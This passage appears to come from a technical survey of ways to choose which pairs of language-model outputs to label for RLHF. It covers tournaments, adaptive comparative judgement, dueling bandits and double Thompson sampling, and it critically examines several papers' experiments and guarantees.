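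Heckel and colleagues prove that their method needs the fewest comparisons possible, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that assuming a Bradley–Terry model can't reduce the number of comparisons by more than a logarithmic factor, provided no match is nearly certain. This limit applies to every rule that uses the model to find close matches. In practice, a logarithmic factor can still mean several times as many comparisons, and their method has wide safety margins. With 100 outputs and 95% confidence, an output needs about 24,000 comparisons before the published rule separates it from one whose win rate is 10 percentage points lower.

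A model can save many more comparisons when some matches have a nearly certain winner. In Maystre and Grossglauser's artificial test, the 200 outputs covered about 40 units of score, so the weaker output had at least a 5% chance of winning in only about one random pair in seven. Random selection therefore used most of its labels on matches whose winner was nearly certain.

### Elo ratings and Swiss InfoGain

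Chess players' ratings come from a system that Arpad Elo devised. After a match, a player with rating $r$ who faced an opponent with rating $r'$ gets a new rating:

$$r_{\text{new}}=r+K(S-E),\qquad E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r'-r)/400}}$$

$S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the expected result, and $K$ scales the change in rating. An unexpected result changes the rating more than an expected one, much as an unexpected label changes a reward model's scores more than an expected label does.

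Because Elo uses each result only once, the order of matches affects the ratings. Suppose everyone starts at 1,000 and $K$ is 32. If A beats B, and B then beats ten newcomers, A finishes at 1,016 and B at 1,121. If B beats the ten newcomers first and then loses to A, A finishes at 1,022 and B at 1,109. The eleven results are the same, but in the first case A gets no extra credit for B's later wins. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once avoids this problem.

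Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos tested Elo and Swiss tournaments as replacements for random pairing in RLHF. They compared eight methods on 100 simulated items, whose true values they drew from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200.

| Method | Choice of pairs | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Random | Fitted to all results |
| Borda–RNG | Random | Number of wins |
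| Borda–Copeland | Round robin | Number of wins |
| Elo–RNG | Random | Elo |
| Elo–Copeland | Round robin | Elo |
| Swiss Tournament | Equal running scores | Elo |
| Elo–RNG+Swiss | Half random, half Swiss | Elo |
| Swiss InfoGain | Largest $p(1-p)$ | Elo |

"Copeland" here means the round-robin schedule. With one label per pair, Borda and Copeland scores are the same, because the output that gets the only vote also has the majority.

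In Swiss InfoGain, all items start with the same rating, so the first pairs are random. In later rounds, the software calculates $p(1-p)$ for each pair, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the first item wins. It favours pairs with values near the maximum of 0.25, even if they come from different score groups, and updates all the ratings at the end of the round. The tournament stops when no informative pairs remain. $p(1-p)$ isn't mutual information, despite the method's name, because it can be high either when two items are closely matched or when there is little data about them.

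The simulated judge could also declare a tie, with a probability of one third for equal items and less for items further apart. With 4,950 comparisons, the round-robin methods' estimates correlated at about 0.96 with the true values. With about 550 comparisons, only the two full Swiss methods consistently beat random pairs scored with a Bradley–Terry model. Random pairs scored by wins or Elo did worse than that baseline, and so did the half-random Swiss tournament.

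In a second experiment, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos varied the budget from 500 to 20,000 comparisons and averaged the results over 100 simulations. Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to overtake it, and the round robin scored by wins needed more than 15,000. They describe these differences as data-efficiency gains of about 86% and 83%.

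### Do those numbers hold up?

The experiments had no human participants, and nobody trained a reward model or policy on the labels. The published account has several problems even when judged only as a simulation of ranking.

The numbers of comparisons are inconsistent. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos write that Swiss InfoGain outperformed the round robin with a ninth of the data in the first experiment, which fits 550 comparisons against 4,950. The second experiment's average of just under 2,500 is about half of 4,950. They say they calibrated the methods to similar budgets in the first experiment, so they may have stopped Swiss InfoGain early there, but they don't report doing this.

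Neither number follows from the printed algorithm, which lists all 4,950 pairs, sorts them by $p(1-p)$ and has the judge compare every pair in every round. The text mentions discarding uninformative pairs but gives no threshold, although the threshold would determine how many comparisons the method uses.

It is also unclear how the software calculates $p$. The printed formula uses the items' true values, which no real project would have. If the software uses them too, Swiss InfoGain can pick close matches without first learning which ones are close. But the formula may only be loosely written. The printed Elo updates also refer to true values, and if the software actually used them there, a strong item's rating would not rise on average, and the Elo methods could hardly have reached such high correlations. Checking the published code would resolve this.

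The amount of noise is also uncertain, because the printed Elo formula uses $e$ in place of 10. Leads of 100, 200 and 400 points give win chances of 64%, 76% and 91% with 10, but 56%, 62% and 73% with $e$. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos quote 64%, 72% and around 90%, which suggests they used 10 in practice. With $e$, a label on a close pair would carry only about a fifth as much information about the items' values as it would with 10.

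The biggest doubt concerns the baseline, a Bradley–Terry fit that starts from zero and takes twenty gradient steps of 0.01. With 550 comparisons, each item appears in about eleven, and the twenty steps cover less than half the distance to the best fit, whereas with 2,500 comparisons they cover most of it. Stopping early can help when labels are scarce, because it limits how far noise can move the scores. But the printed algorithm also omits the line that would reset the gradient between steps, and without it the scores would swing back and forth around the best fit however many comparisons were used.

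A rough calculation with Fisher information also suggests that the baseline performed worse than it should have. When each item has its own score, the information from a label is at most 0.25, which occurs when the two items are evenly matched. With the base-10 curve, the average for random pairs from this population is about 0.17. Ignoring ties, a fully fitted model should therefore need fewer than 4,000 random pairs to match the best that any selection rule could do with 2,500 labels. The reported figure is more than four times as high. In their first experiment, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos note that the other methods perform similarly to the round robin when given the same 4,950 comparisons. That fits the calculation, but not their later finding that the Bradley–Terry baseline needs 20,000 pairs to match the round robin.

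They also tried Quicksort but left it out of their figures because it did poorly. However, they scored outputs by Borda counts, whereas Maystre and Grossglauser fit a Bradley–Terry model to the comparison results, so the poor result is little evidence against repeated sorting.

### How much can close matches save?

The rate at which labelers agree gives a ceiling on the savings. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first output, two people chosen at random agree with probability

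$$p^2+(1-p)^2=1-2p(1-p)$$

The average of $p(1-p)$ over random pairs is therefore half the rate of disagreement. Preference data typically has 60–75% agreement, so the average is between 0.125 and 0.20. Using only perfectly even pairs would raise it to 0.25, which is 1.25 to 2 times as much information per label, so a developer ranking the whole pool could save at most about 20–50% of the labels.

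This ceiling applies when each output has its own score. A reward model that computes scores from shared features can also gain from comparing outputs that differ a lot. A developer who needs only the best few outputs can save more labels by dropping weak ones early.

### Portfolios in a Swiss tournament

Examiners have used Swiss pairing with human judges in a method called adaptive comparative judgement. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt present it as an alternative to marking for work that is hard to describe in a mark scheme. In *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, Kimbell (2021) recounts its development at his university, Goldsmiths, and the dispute that followed.

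In a 2009 trial, 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios from seventeen schools. The first four rounds followed the Swiss system. After that, the software estimated each portfolio's score from all the results so far and chose pairs in which the stronger portfolio had about a two-in-three chance of winning. Judges could see the difference between such portfolios, and each comparison still gave about 90% as much information as an even match. The judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of those possible, and the reported reliability was 0.95.

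Reliability here means the share of the variance in the estimated scores that reflects real differences. The scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical error of 0.67, so their reliability was about $1-(0.67/3)^2 = 0.95$.

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate this figure, even to above 0.8 for random data with no real differences. This is probably because luck in the early rounds influences later pairings. In random data, about one portfolio in sixteen wins all four Swiss rounds. These portfolios then meet other lucky ones, and the group keeps its high scores because its members' wins and losses against one another balance out. Few later matches compare them with the unlucky group, so the formula counts early luck as real variance.

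A test with the International Baccalaureate found a similar problem with real judges. Two teams ranked the same essays with a reported reliability of 0.95. Their rankings should therefore have correlated at about that level, but the correlation was only 0.64. Differences in taste between the teams may explain part of the gap. In two studies of mathematics assessment, however, the rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, close to the reported reliability of around 0.9.

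Rangel-Smith and Lynch, who worked on the software, ran their own simulations and accepted much of the criticism. They found that the inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent, but that with expert judges, adaptive pairing could reach a given level of true reliability ten rounds earlier than random pairing. They proposed pairing only portfolios whose scores were at least 1.5 to 2.5 units apart, and not trusting the reliability figure until after 15 rounds with the smaller gap or 12 with the larger. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible, but asked whether adaptivity was worthwhile when random pairs would give a secure result with somewhat more judging. Kimbell answered that adaptivity is a matter of degree, and that examiners can keep its benefits while limiting the bias.

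The answer to Bramley's question depends on how widely the scores are spread. He considers a standard deviation of 1.9 realistic. At that spread, $p(1-p)$ averages about 0.125 for random pairs and is 0.149 for a pair 1.5 units apart, so the repaired method gains only about 20% per label. A pair 2.5 units apart gives 0.07, which is below the average for random pairs. Rangel-Smith and Lynch use a standard deviation of 6.6 for expert judges. At that spread, random pairs average about 0.04, so a pair 1.5 units apart gives more than three times as much information.

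A spread of 1.9 implies that two judges agree on about 75% of random pairs, which is the upper end of the range for preference data. RLHF therefore looks more like the case where adaptive pairing gains little. A developer who uses adaptive pairing anyway should test the scores on a separate set of labels for random pairs, because a statistic computed from the selected matches may be inflated in the same way.

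### Knockouts with language models as judges

*T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes how T-Tech, a Moscow company, used knockout tournaments to produce training data for a reward model. Several language models each answered the same instruction. The bracket first matched models of similar size or type, to avoid wasting comparisons on obvious wins by large models over small ones. An LLM judge that wasn't in the tournament compared each pair in both orders, and T-Tech discarded the pair if the order changed the verdict.

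The tournament yields more labels than it has matches. If A beats B in the final, T-Tech also records A as better than every output already ranked below B. Each round therefore adds $n/2$ labels for $n$ outputs, or $\frac{n}{2}\log_2 n$ in total. Sixteen outputs form 120 possible pairs, and the tournament labels 32 of them with 15 matches.

T-Tech tested a reward model with 8 billion parameters on a Russian translation of the benchmark RewardBench 2. The model scored 0.533 when trained without the roughly 17 inferred labels per tournament of this size and 0.587 when trained with them. The inferred labels evidently helped, but T-Tech didn't test a reward model trained on the same number of directly judged pairs or compare the tournament with random pairing. On a separate test, T-Tech's larger reward model separated good answers from bad ones better than four open alternatives did, but the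 models differed in many other ways, so the result can't be credited to the tournament.

Inferred labels are riskier with people. If each of two judgments has a 70% chance of being right, both are right only 49% of the time, although the inferred result may still be correct by chance. When preferences form a cycle, the inference can be wrong even if every match reflects the majority view. In the earlier cycle, two majority wins in a knockout could imply that practical steps beat consolations, although 65% of people preferred consolations.

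Other recent projects use knockouts to evaluate answers or pick the best one. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), an LLM judge scores both answers in each match, and an answer's final score is the average over its matches. An answer that loses in the first round therefore has only one score, while the winner of an eight-answer tournament has three. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), a trained reward model judges a knockout among sampled answers to mathematics problems. The accuracy of the surviving answers rose each round, and the number of comparisons grew only in proportion to the number of answers.

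A knockout works best when the judge can tell with near certainty which output is better. A capable judge can often do this for mathematics problems, which have correct answers, but two pieces of career advice rarely differ so clearly. Software can also easily rerun a match with the outputs in the opposite order and start the next round within seconds, while people running a project with human labelers have to wait for their judgments.

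LLM judges make mistakes too, but many of their mistakes are systematic. T-Tech found that one of its judges consistently preferred longer answers, whatever their quality. Such a bias gives long answers an advantage in every round, and asking the same judge again wouldn't correct it. With human labelers, one person's mistake or unusual taste is more likely to eliminate a strong answer, and asking several people about each match reduces that risk.

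## Can a learner look for good outputs while it learns what people prefer?

Optimal designs and tournaments treat each comparison only as a source of information. That is reasonable when a developer pays people to read whatever appears. But sometimes the people comparing outputs are users of a live product, who came for career advice, for example, and may leave after two bad answers. A developer who learns from their choices wants to show them good outputs as often as possible while still learning which ones are good.

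Yue, Joachims and colleagues called this kind of problem the dueling bandit in a 2012 paper. "Bandit" comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines has to divide her coins between those that have paid well and those she has hardly tried. In a dueling bandit, a learner picks two of $K$ options per round and sees only which one wins. Yan (2022), in *Offline Evaluation via Human Preference Judgments*, says dueling bandits are mainly used to test search engines. In these tests, software mixes the results of two ranking programs on one page, and the user's clicks show which program did better.

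Dudík and colleagues added context in 2015. In their version, each round begins with some information about the situation, and the best option depends on that information. For a language model, the prompt is the context and the outputs in the candidate pool are the options.

The usual measure of success is regret, the total amount by which the options shown fell short of the best one. Suppose option 1 is the Condorcet winner and beats option $i$ with probability $p_{1i}$. A round that compares options $i$ and $j$ then adds

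$$\frac{(p_{1i}-0.5)+(p_{1j}-0.5)}{2}$$

In the first population from the voting example, practical steps (A) beat both the mixed answer (B) and consolations (C) by 60% to 40%. Comparing B with C adds 0.10 to the learner's regret, comparing A with B or C adds 0.05, and comparing A with itself adds nothing. Random pairing adds 0.067 per round on average, however long it continues, so its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly, for instance with the square root of the number of rounds. To stop the regret growing altogether, the learner has to compare A with itself, which gives it no information about what people prefer.

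### Which winner?

That formula requires a Condorcet winner. The majority cycle from the same example has none, so the learner needs another target. Each output beats exactly one other, so all three have the same Copeland score, and regret based on that score is zero whatever the learner shows. The Borda winner is B, which wins 57.5% of the time on average. Dudík and colleagues chose the von Neumann winner as their target.

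Yan cites evidence on how often the problem arises. Zoghi and colleagues found that when people compare search engines' ranking programs, a Condorcet winner rapidly becomes less likely as the number of programs grows. But Carterette and colleagues collected expert judgments of search results in 2008, and more than 99% of the sets of three documents were consistent, meaning that if the first beat the second and the second beat the third, the first also beat the third. This suggests that cycles are rare within one person's judgments, but it is weaker evidence about majority preferences.

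Most papers that apply dueling bandits to language models avoid the choice by assuming that every output has a single score and that a higher score means a better chance of beating any opponent. The top-scoring output is then the Condorcet, Copeland and Borda winner. The papers' guarantees therefore don't cover populations whose preferences form a cycle, or even the first population above, where A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner.

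### Two draws from the posterior

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a simple way to balance learning against showing good options. The learner keeps a posterior, which assigns a probability to each possible set of scores based on the labels so far. It draws one set according to these probabilities and picks the option with the highest score in that set, so an option's chance of being picked equals its chance of being the best. Wu and Liu adapted the method to pairs in 2016 by drawing twice, and called it double Thompson sampling.

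Suppose four reward models are equally plausible given the labels so far, and that they give these invented scores to three answers to the career prompt. The third answer is the list that advises the user to resign tomorrow.

| Reward model | Practical | Mixed | Resignation | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Practical |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −2.0 | Practical |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Mixed |
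| 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −2.0 | Mixed |

The software draws a model at random, say model 2, and takes the list it ranks first, the practical list. It draws again and gets model 1, which ranks the same list first, so it draws once more and gets model 3, which ranks the mixed list first. A labeler then compares the practical list with the mixed one. The resignation list never appears, because none of the four models ranks it first. If a fifth model ranked it first, it would appear in just under half of all pairs, so double Thompson sampling doesn't drop an output while there is a fair chance that it is the best.

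InfoMax picks the pair whose predicted result varies most across the plausible models. For the same four models, the predictions are:

| Pair | Chance that the first wins, by model | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Practical against mixed | 62%, 62%, 40%, 40% | 11 points |
| Practical against resignation | 67%, 96%, 60%, 94% | 16 points |
| Mixed against resignation | 55%, 93%, 69%, 96% | 17 points |

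InfoMax compares the mixed list with the resignation list. Although all four models already agree that the resignation list isn't the best answer, the label would help to show whether it is slightly or much worse than the mixed list. The size of that difference doesn't matter to a user who wants advice, but it may be useful for training a reward model that will later score thousands of other outputs, some of them just as rash.

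MaxMinLCB, which Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause proposed in 2024, treats the choice as a game between a leader and a follower. For every pair, the software computes a lower confidence bound, which is a pessimistic estimate of the leader's chance of winning. The follower is the rival that gives the leader its lowest bound, and the leader is the output whose lowest bound is highest. If the lowest of the four predictions serves as the bound, the practical list's worst figure is 40%, the mixed list's is 38% and the resignation list's is 4%. The practical list therefore leads, and the mixed list follows. Double Thompson sampling gives the same result here, but MaxMinLCB does so without random draws.

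### A tenfold saving with a simulated judge

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested double Thompson sampling and InfoMax at Google DeepMind on Gemini Nano, a small language model that they left unchanged. The model wrote 100 outputs for each prompt. A selection rule picked two, and a simulated judge chose between them. The judge was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and fitted to Anthropic's human preference data. After every 32 labels, the software updated an ensemble of ten small networks that used Gemini Nano's features to score outputs.

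To measure progress, Dwaracherla and colleagues had the learned reward model pick the best of 100 new outputs for each of 2,048 held-out prompts, and the judge compared its picks with ordinary outputs from Gemini Nano. InfoMax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. They suggest that InfoMax kept refining the scores of outputs that earlier labels had shown to be poor. Random pairing needed 30,000 labels to reach a result that double Thompson sampling matched with about a tenth as many.

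One prompt shows how tracking uncertainty can help. The judge preferred one answer to another 57.5% of the time, but at some points double Thompson sampling's reward model wrongly favoured the other. Its confidence interval still included the correct preference, so the method had not ruled it out, and later labels corrected the mistake. Boltzmann exploration, which favours high-scoring outputs and ignores uncertainty, made the same mistake and never recovered.

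No theorem supports the experiment's result. Its measure of success also suits double Thompson sampling, because picking the best of 100 outputs depends mostly on ranking the top few correctly. The judge was at least noisy, giving the same answer twice on the same pair only about 62% of the time. But it drew its answers from a Bradley–Terry model, the same kind of model the learner assumed, and it also scored the final results.

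In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers also trained the language model. Gemma 9B, a model with nine billion parameters, generated sixteen outputs per prompt. The researchers used an ensemble of 100 small networks and the InfoMax rule to choose which two to compare, and updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels. In one example, the prompt asked whether a remark about water intake was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

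With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Ordinary RLHF drew all its pairs from the starting model and trained the policy once, at the end. A third version updated the policy continually but picked two of the sixteen outputs at random, and it also did much better than ordinary RLHF. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore reflects both continual updating and the choice of pairs. The judge was again simulated, using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

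Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain, with one million labels achieving what would otherwise take a billion. They get this figure by fitting a curve to each method's results and extending it. For ordinary RLHF, the curve extends to about 5,000 times the largest number of labels they tested, so the thousandfold gain is a conjecture.

Unfortunately, the 2026 experiment did not compare InfoMax with double Thompson sampling, which had done better than InfoMax in 2024. InfoMax may suit the newer set-up better. In the earlier experiment, the candidates always came from the same unimproved model, so there were always new poor outputs that InfoMax could use labels on. In the 2026 experiment, the policy produced fewer poor outputs as it improved, so more of the uncertainty was about outputs that a user might see.

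### Early guarantees and what they assume

Three other early papers on the subject, from 2023 and early 2024, gave proofs. Their tests used models that are small by current standards.

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, use each duel to measure one output. Like Heckel and colleagues, they estimate an output's Borda score from its win rate against random rivals. They keep an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of that score for each output. Their rule, AE-Borda, first picks the prompt with the largest gap between the highest optimistic estimate and the highest pessimistic estimate. For example, it picks a prompt whose best answer might win between 55% and 85% of the time over one whose best answer might win between 70% and 75%. It then picks the output with the highest optimistic estimate for that prompt and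 compares it with a random rival.

Their proof assumes that both the scores and the Borda scores vary smoothly from one output to another, with a known limit on how rough they can be. If the functions are linear in $d$ features, the final policy's shortfall on its worst prompt is at most proportional to

$$\frac{d\log T}{\sqrt T}$$

after $T$ labels. This is the same simple regret that Scheid and colleagues use. Although Mehta and colleagues call the problem a dueling bandit, they don't charge the learner for poor outputs shown along the way.

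For language models, Mehta and colleagues had to change the rule. A rival drawn at random from all possible text would be gibberish, and beating it would prove nothing, so they draw rivals from the starting model. They estimate uncertainty with dropout, switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the predictions change. They tested the method on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and GPT-4o as the judge of the results. They report performance more than 13% better than the baselines for the same number of labels, which doesn't mean the method needs 13% fewer labels. They also call the results somewhat noisy, because they could run each experiment only a few times.

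In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) object that choosing the rival at random can waste labels. They also object to the assumption about Borda scores. Under a Bradley–Terry model with linear scores, an output's Borda score is an average of logistic curves and generally isn't linear in the same features. Mehta and colleagues concede that their assumption is stronger than usual. They checked it on simulated reward functions and found that the Borda function almost always stayed within the limit that applied to the scores.

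As an alternative, Das and colleagues propose APO, which uses a Fisher information matrix to pick the prompt and pair of outputs whose score difference is most uncertain. APO is therefore close to an optimal design built one label at a time, and its rule does not favour good outputs. Assuming a linear reward and Bradley–Terry labels, they prove that the final policy's shortfall on its worst prompt shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

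They describe their target as stronger than that of Mehta and colleagues because, they say, a Condorcet winner is always a Borda winner. The first population above is a counterexample. Under the Bradley–Terry model they assume, however, the two winners are the same output, so the targets don't differ.

Das and colleagues also construct a case in which picking prompts at random fails. As in the example by Mukherjee and colleagues, one feature matters on only one prompt in 1,000, but here the better answer to that prompt is somewhat worse on the feature that decides all the others. With 50 labels and a 99.9% chance that the better answer wins each comparison, there is about a 90% chance that random choice misses the rare prompt and every label favours the better answer. The fitted model then relies only on the common feature and picks the wrong answer to the rare prompt, which scores 6.9 lower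 than the right one, but the average loss over all prompts is only 0.007. The result therefore matters much more to a developer who needs a good answer to every prompt than to one who cares about the average user.

Das and colleagues report that APO led to better policies than random choice in experiments with GPT-2 on film reviews and with Gemma 2B on Anthropic's preference data. They used a batch version of the rule, altered to reduce computation.

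### Asking only when uncertain

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) presents APPO, an algorithm that saves labels by skipping comparisons. APPO draws one output at random, then finds the output with the highest optimistic estimate of its lead over the first. If earlier labels cover the feature difference between the two, APPO shows the pair without collecting a preference. Otherwise, it replaces the second output with one drawn from the current policy and collects a preference.

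The proof assumes a linear reward and a known minimum gap $\Delta$, the smallest difference in score between the best output and any worse one, over all prompts. However many rounds there are, total regret is at most proportional to $d^2/\Delta$ and the number of labels to $d^2/\Delta^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $d = 16$ features and a gap of 0.1, $d^2/\Delta^2$ is 25,600. Near-duplicates make this bound much weaker, since two versions of the best answer that differ in score by 0.001 raise $d^2/\Delta^2$ to 256 million.

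Ji and colleagues also define regret in a way that favors the algorithm, counting only the output it picks and not the random one shown beside it. They reason that only the selected answer matters because users will take the better of the two. But a user still has to read both answers to choose. If the random output counted too, regret would grow in every round, as it does with random pairing.

The version for language models, ADPO, drops the theory's measure of uncertainty, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this version. ADPO collects a label when the model's scores for two outputs are less than 1.5 apart, which corresponds to a predicted chance below 82% that the higher-scoring output is preferred. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed, but the text and results fit this reading.) For all other pairs, ADPO trains on the model's prediction as if it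 were a label. Choosing pairs by score gap is uncertainty sampling, which doesn't distinguish pairs that people find nearly equal from pairs on which the model has too little data.

They tested it with a 7-billion-parameter model on a public preference dataset, using the average score on six standard benchmarks.

| Training | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None after the demonstrations | 0 | 57.29 |
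| DPO on part of the data | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO on all the data | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without its own predictions as labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that ADPO outperforms DPO with about half the labels, but their table supports a more modest claim, because ordinary DPO had already made nearly all its progress after 35,700 labels without any selection. Most of the remaining labels were therefore redundant under either method. ADPO's lead of 0.35 points also disappears without training on its own predictions, which suggests that the lead came more from those predictions than from the choice of pairs. ADPO did worse than DPO on three of the six benchmarks. The benchmarks test things like mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge, and none measures whether people prefer the model's answers.

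### How optimism can stall

Many bandit algorithms are optimistic. When the evidence leaves a range of possible values for an option, the learner assumes the value is near the top of that range. It then either gains from choosing a good option or lowers its estimate of a bad one. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that this reasoning can fail with comparisons, because a label reveals only the difference between two outputs.

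The first algorithm they criticize is VPO. In each round, the current policy writes both outputs and a person compares them. The software then looks for a reward function that fits the labels and also gives the best achievable policy the largest possible advantage over a fixed baseline. Suppose the practical list truly scores 1, the mixed list and the consolations score 0, and the baseline always writes the practical list. The policy starts by writing all three equally often, so the first comparison has a 4/9 chance of leaving out the practical list. If it does, the label doesn't limit how far the practical list's score can fall below the other two. Lowering that score makes the other two look better relative to the baseline, so the optimistic fit ranks the practical list last.

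The retrained policy almost never writes the practical list. The next comparison is again between the mixed list and the consolations, and more labels on that pair can't correct the mistake. If $r_{\max}$ is the largest score allowed and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, each draw now has at most an $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$ chance of producing the practical list. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least $4/(9e)$, or 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable value for

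$$\tfrac12\,e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$$

rounds. With a maximum score of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. With a weight of 0.02, which Li and Yan cite as typical of practice, it is more than $10^{21}$. Regret grows linearly throughout.

An obvious fix is to compare the current policy's output with one from the baseline. Li and Yan interpret two other algorithms, XPO and SELM, as doing this with the starting model as the baseline. But if the starting model mostly writes terrible answers, the new output almost always wins. Suppose the terrible answer scores 0 and two good ones score 10 and 8. The good answers beat it 99.995% and 99.97% of the time, so thousands of labels may not be enough to tell which is better. The second lower bound is much weaker than the first, though, because it guarantees a loss of only 0.01 per round, with a probability of at least 1/64.

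Li and Yan address this by updating the baseline. One output comes from the current policy and the other from the policy of the round before, and the optimistic estimate uses the latest policy as its baseline. A new policy favours outputs whose lead over the previous policy is uncertain, so comparing the two policies tests that lead. The previous policy also becomes harder to beat as the policies improve, which keeps the results informative. They prove that regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is close to $\sqrt{T}$ when $\beta$ is small, and that it does not depend exponentially on any other parameter of the model.

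The guarantee covers a single prompt with a fixed list of outputs, and the bound includes the square of the number of outputs as a factor. That factor is 256 for sixteen answers to the career prompt, but a language model can write a practically unlimited number of answers. The lower bounds come from examples designed to make particular algorithms fail. Double Thompson sampling would probably not fail on the first example, because many plausible sets of scores would still rank the practical list first until it had been compared with another answer. Comparing random pairs of the three answers in 5% of rounds would also help, since the practical list would appear in a comparison after about 30 rounds on average.

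### What a poor output costs

Low regret is a sensible goal for a search engine or chatbot with live users, because every poor output gives someone a bad experience. Paid labelers, however, get the same fee whether the two outputs they compare are good or bad. Yan's crowdsourced judgments of search results cost nearly 36 cents each on average, and a developer paying that much for labels has little reason to pay extra to show only good outputs.

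The alternative goal is identification, which means finding the best option, or one close to it, with as few comparisons as possible. Each comparison then counts equally, however good or bad the outputs are. The two goals can favor different pairs. For example, comparing two very bad answers that differ only in warmth could show how much people value warmth, and a reward model could apply that to good answers on other prompts. Measured by regret, though, this is one of the worst pairs to show, because both answers are bad. A reward model also needs some bad outputs in its training data, because the policy may later find bad outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

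Identifying the best output is therefore a better goal for most paid labelling than minimizing regret. Mehta and colleagues and Das and colleagues in effect adopt this goal when they judge only the final policy. Dwaracherla and colleagues likewise never penalized double Thompson sampling for the poor outputs it showed. It succeeded in their experiment because it concentrated on likely winners, which also helps to identify the best output.

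Yan's master's thesis at the University of Waterloo is a rare attempt to choose such an algorithm for use with real people. Yan wanted to find the best passages for each search query, so that search engines could be scored on how highly they ranked them. One query, "Who is Jaffe?", had a pool of 92 passages. Judging every pair once would take 4,186 comparisons and cost about $1,500 at Yan's average price.

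Yan sets three requirements. The number of comparisons should grow roughly in proportion to the number of items, the algorithm must cope with near-ties, and it should seldom repeat a pair, because every repeat needs a different person. Most dueling bandit algorithms don't meet the last two, because they assume that one option in each pair is truly better and that the learner can repeat a comparison until this becomes clear. For the Jaffe query, one good passage describes the actor Nicole Jaffe and another describes the actor Taliesin Jaffe. People may never agree on which is the better answer, and an algorithm that keeps comparing the two until one wins could use a large share of its comparisons on that pair.

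Yan simulated seven algorithms, including double Thompson sampling and the active ranking method of Heckel and colleagues, 1,000 times on two artificial cases chosen as opposite extremes. Two algorithms stood out. Yan modified one of them, a tournament-like method by Clarke and colleagues, based on the simulations, and crowd workers then made more than 10,000 judgments with it. The thesis shows that an adaptive method can run on human judgments at that scale. But Yan tested double Thompson sampling only in simulation, so the thesis provides no evidence of how it performs when people supply the labels.

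## Do chosen pairs produce better models than random pairs?

A selection rule can produce an accurate ranking or reward model without leading to a better language model. In 2026, three research groups trained language models on chosen pairs and on random ones, and their results seem to conflict. One group found rules that produced more than twice the benchmark gain of random pairs. Another found that random pairs performed at least as well as chosen ones. The third matched the results of ordinary RLHF with less than a tenth of the labels. The groups used different rules and drew their outputs from different pools, which explains much of the conflict.

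### Thirty models and one judge

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine selection rules on about 60,000 prompts. Thirty open-weight language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered every prompt, and each rule picked two of the thirty outputs to compare. An LLM judge rated outputs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the output with the higher average won. The same pair therefore always got the same label.

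After every 64 prompts, the software updated an ensemble of 20 small networks, which gave each output an estimated score and a plausible range around it. Suppose the ensemble has reached these invented estimates for four answers to the career prompt:

| Output | Estimated score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Mixed | 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.5 |
| Consolations | −0.5 | −0.8 to −0.2 |
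| Resignation | −0.4 | −1.4 to 0.6 |

Double Thompson sampling compares likely winners, so it always pairs the practical list with the mixed one. InfoMax picks the pair whose result is most uncertain. Here that is the two poor answers, because the chance that consolations beat resignation could be anywhere from 20% to 77%.

Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules that pair a good answer with a bad one. DRTS, short for double reversed Thompson sampling, draws a random score for each output from that output's range and takes the output with the highest score, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. Here the first draw picks the practical list 58% of the time and the mixed list otherwise, and the second picks consolations 55% of the time and resignation otherwise. DeltaUCB, which involves no chance, picks the pair whose gap would be widest if one output scored at the top of its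 range and the other at the bottom. Here it pairs the mixed list, which could score as high as 1.5, with the resignation list, which could score as low as −1.4.

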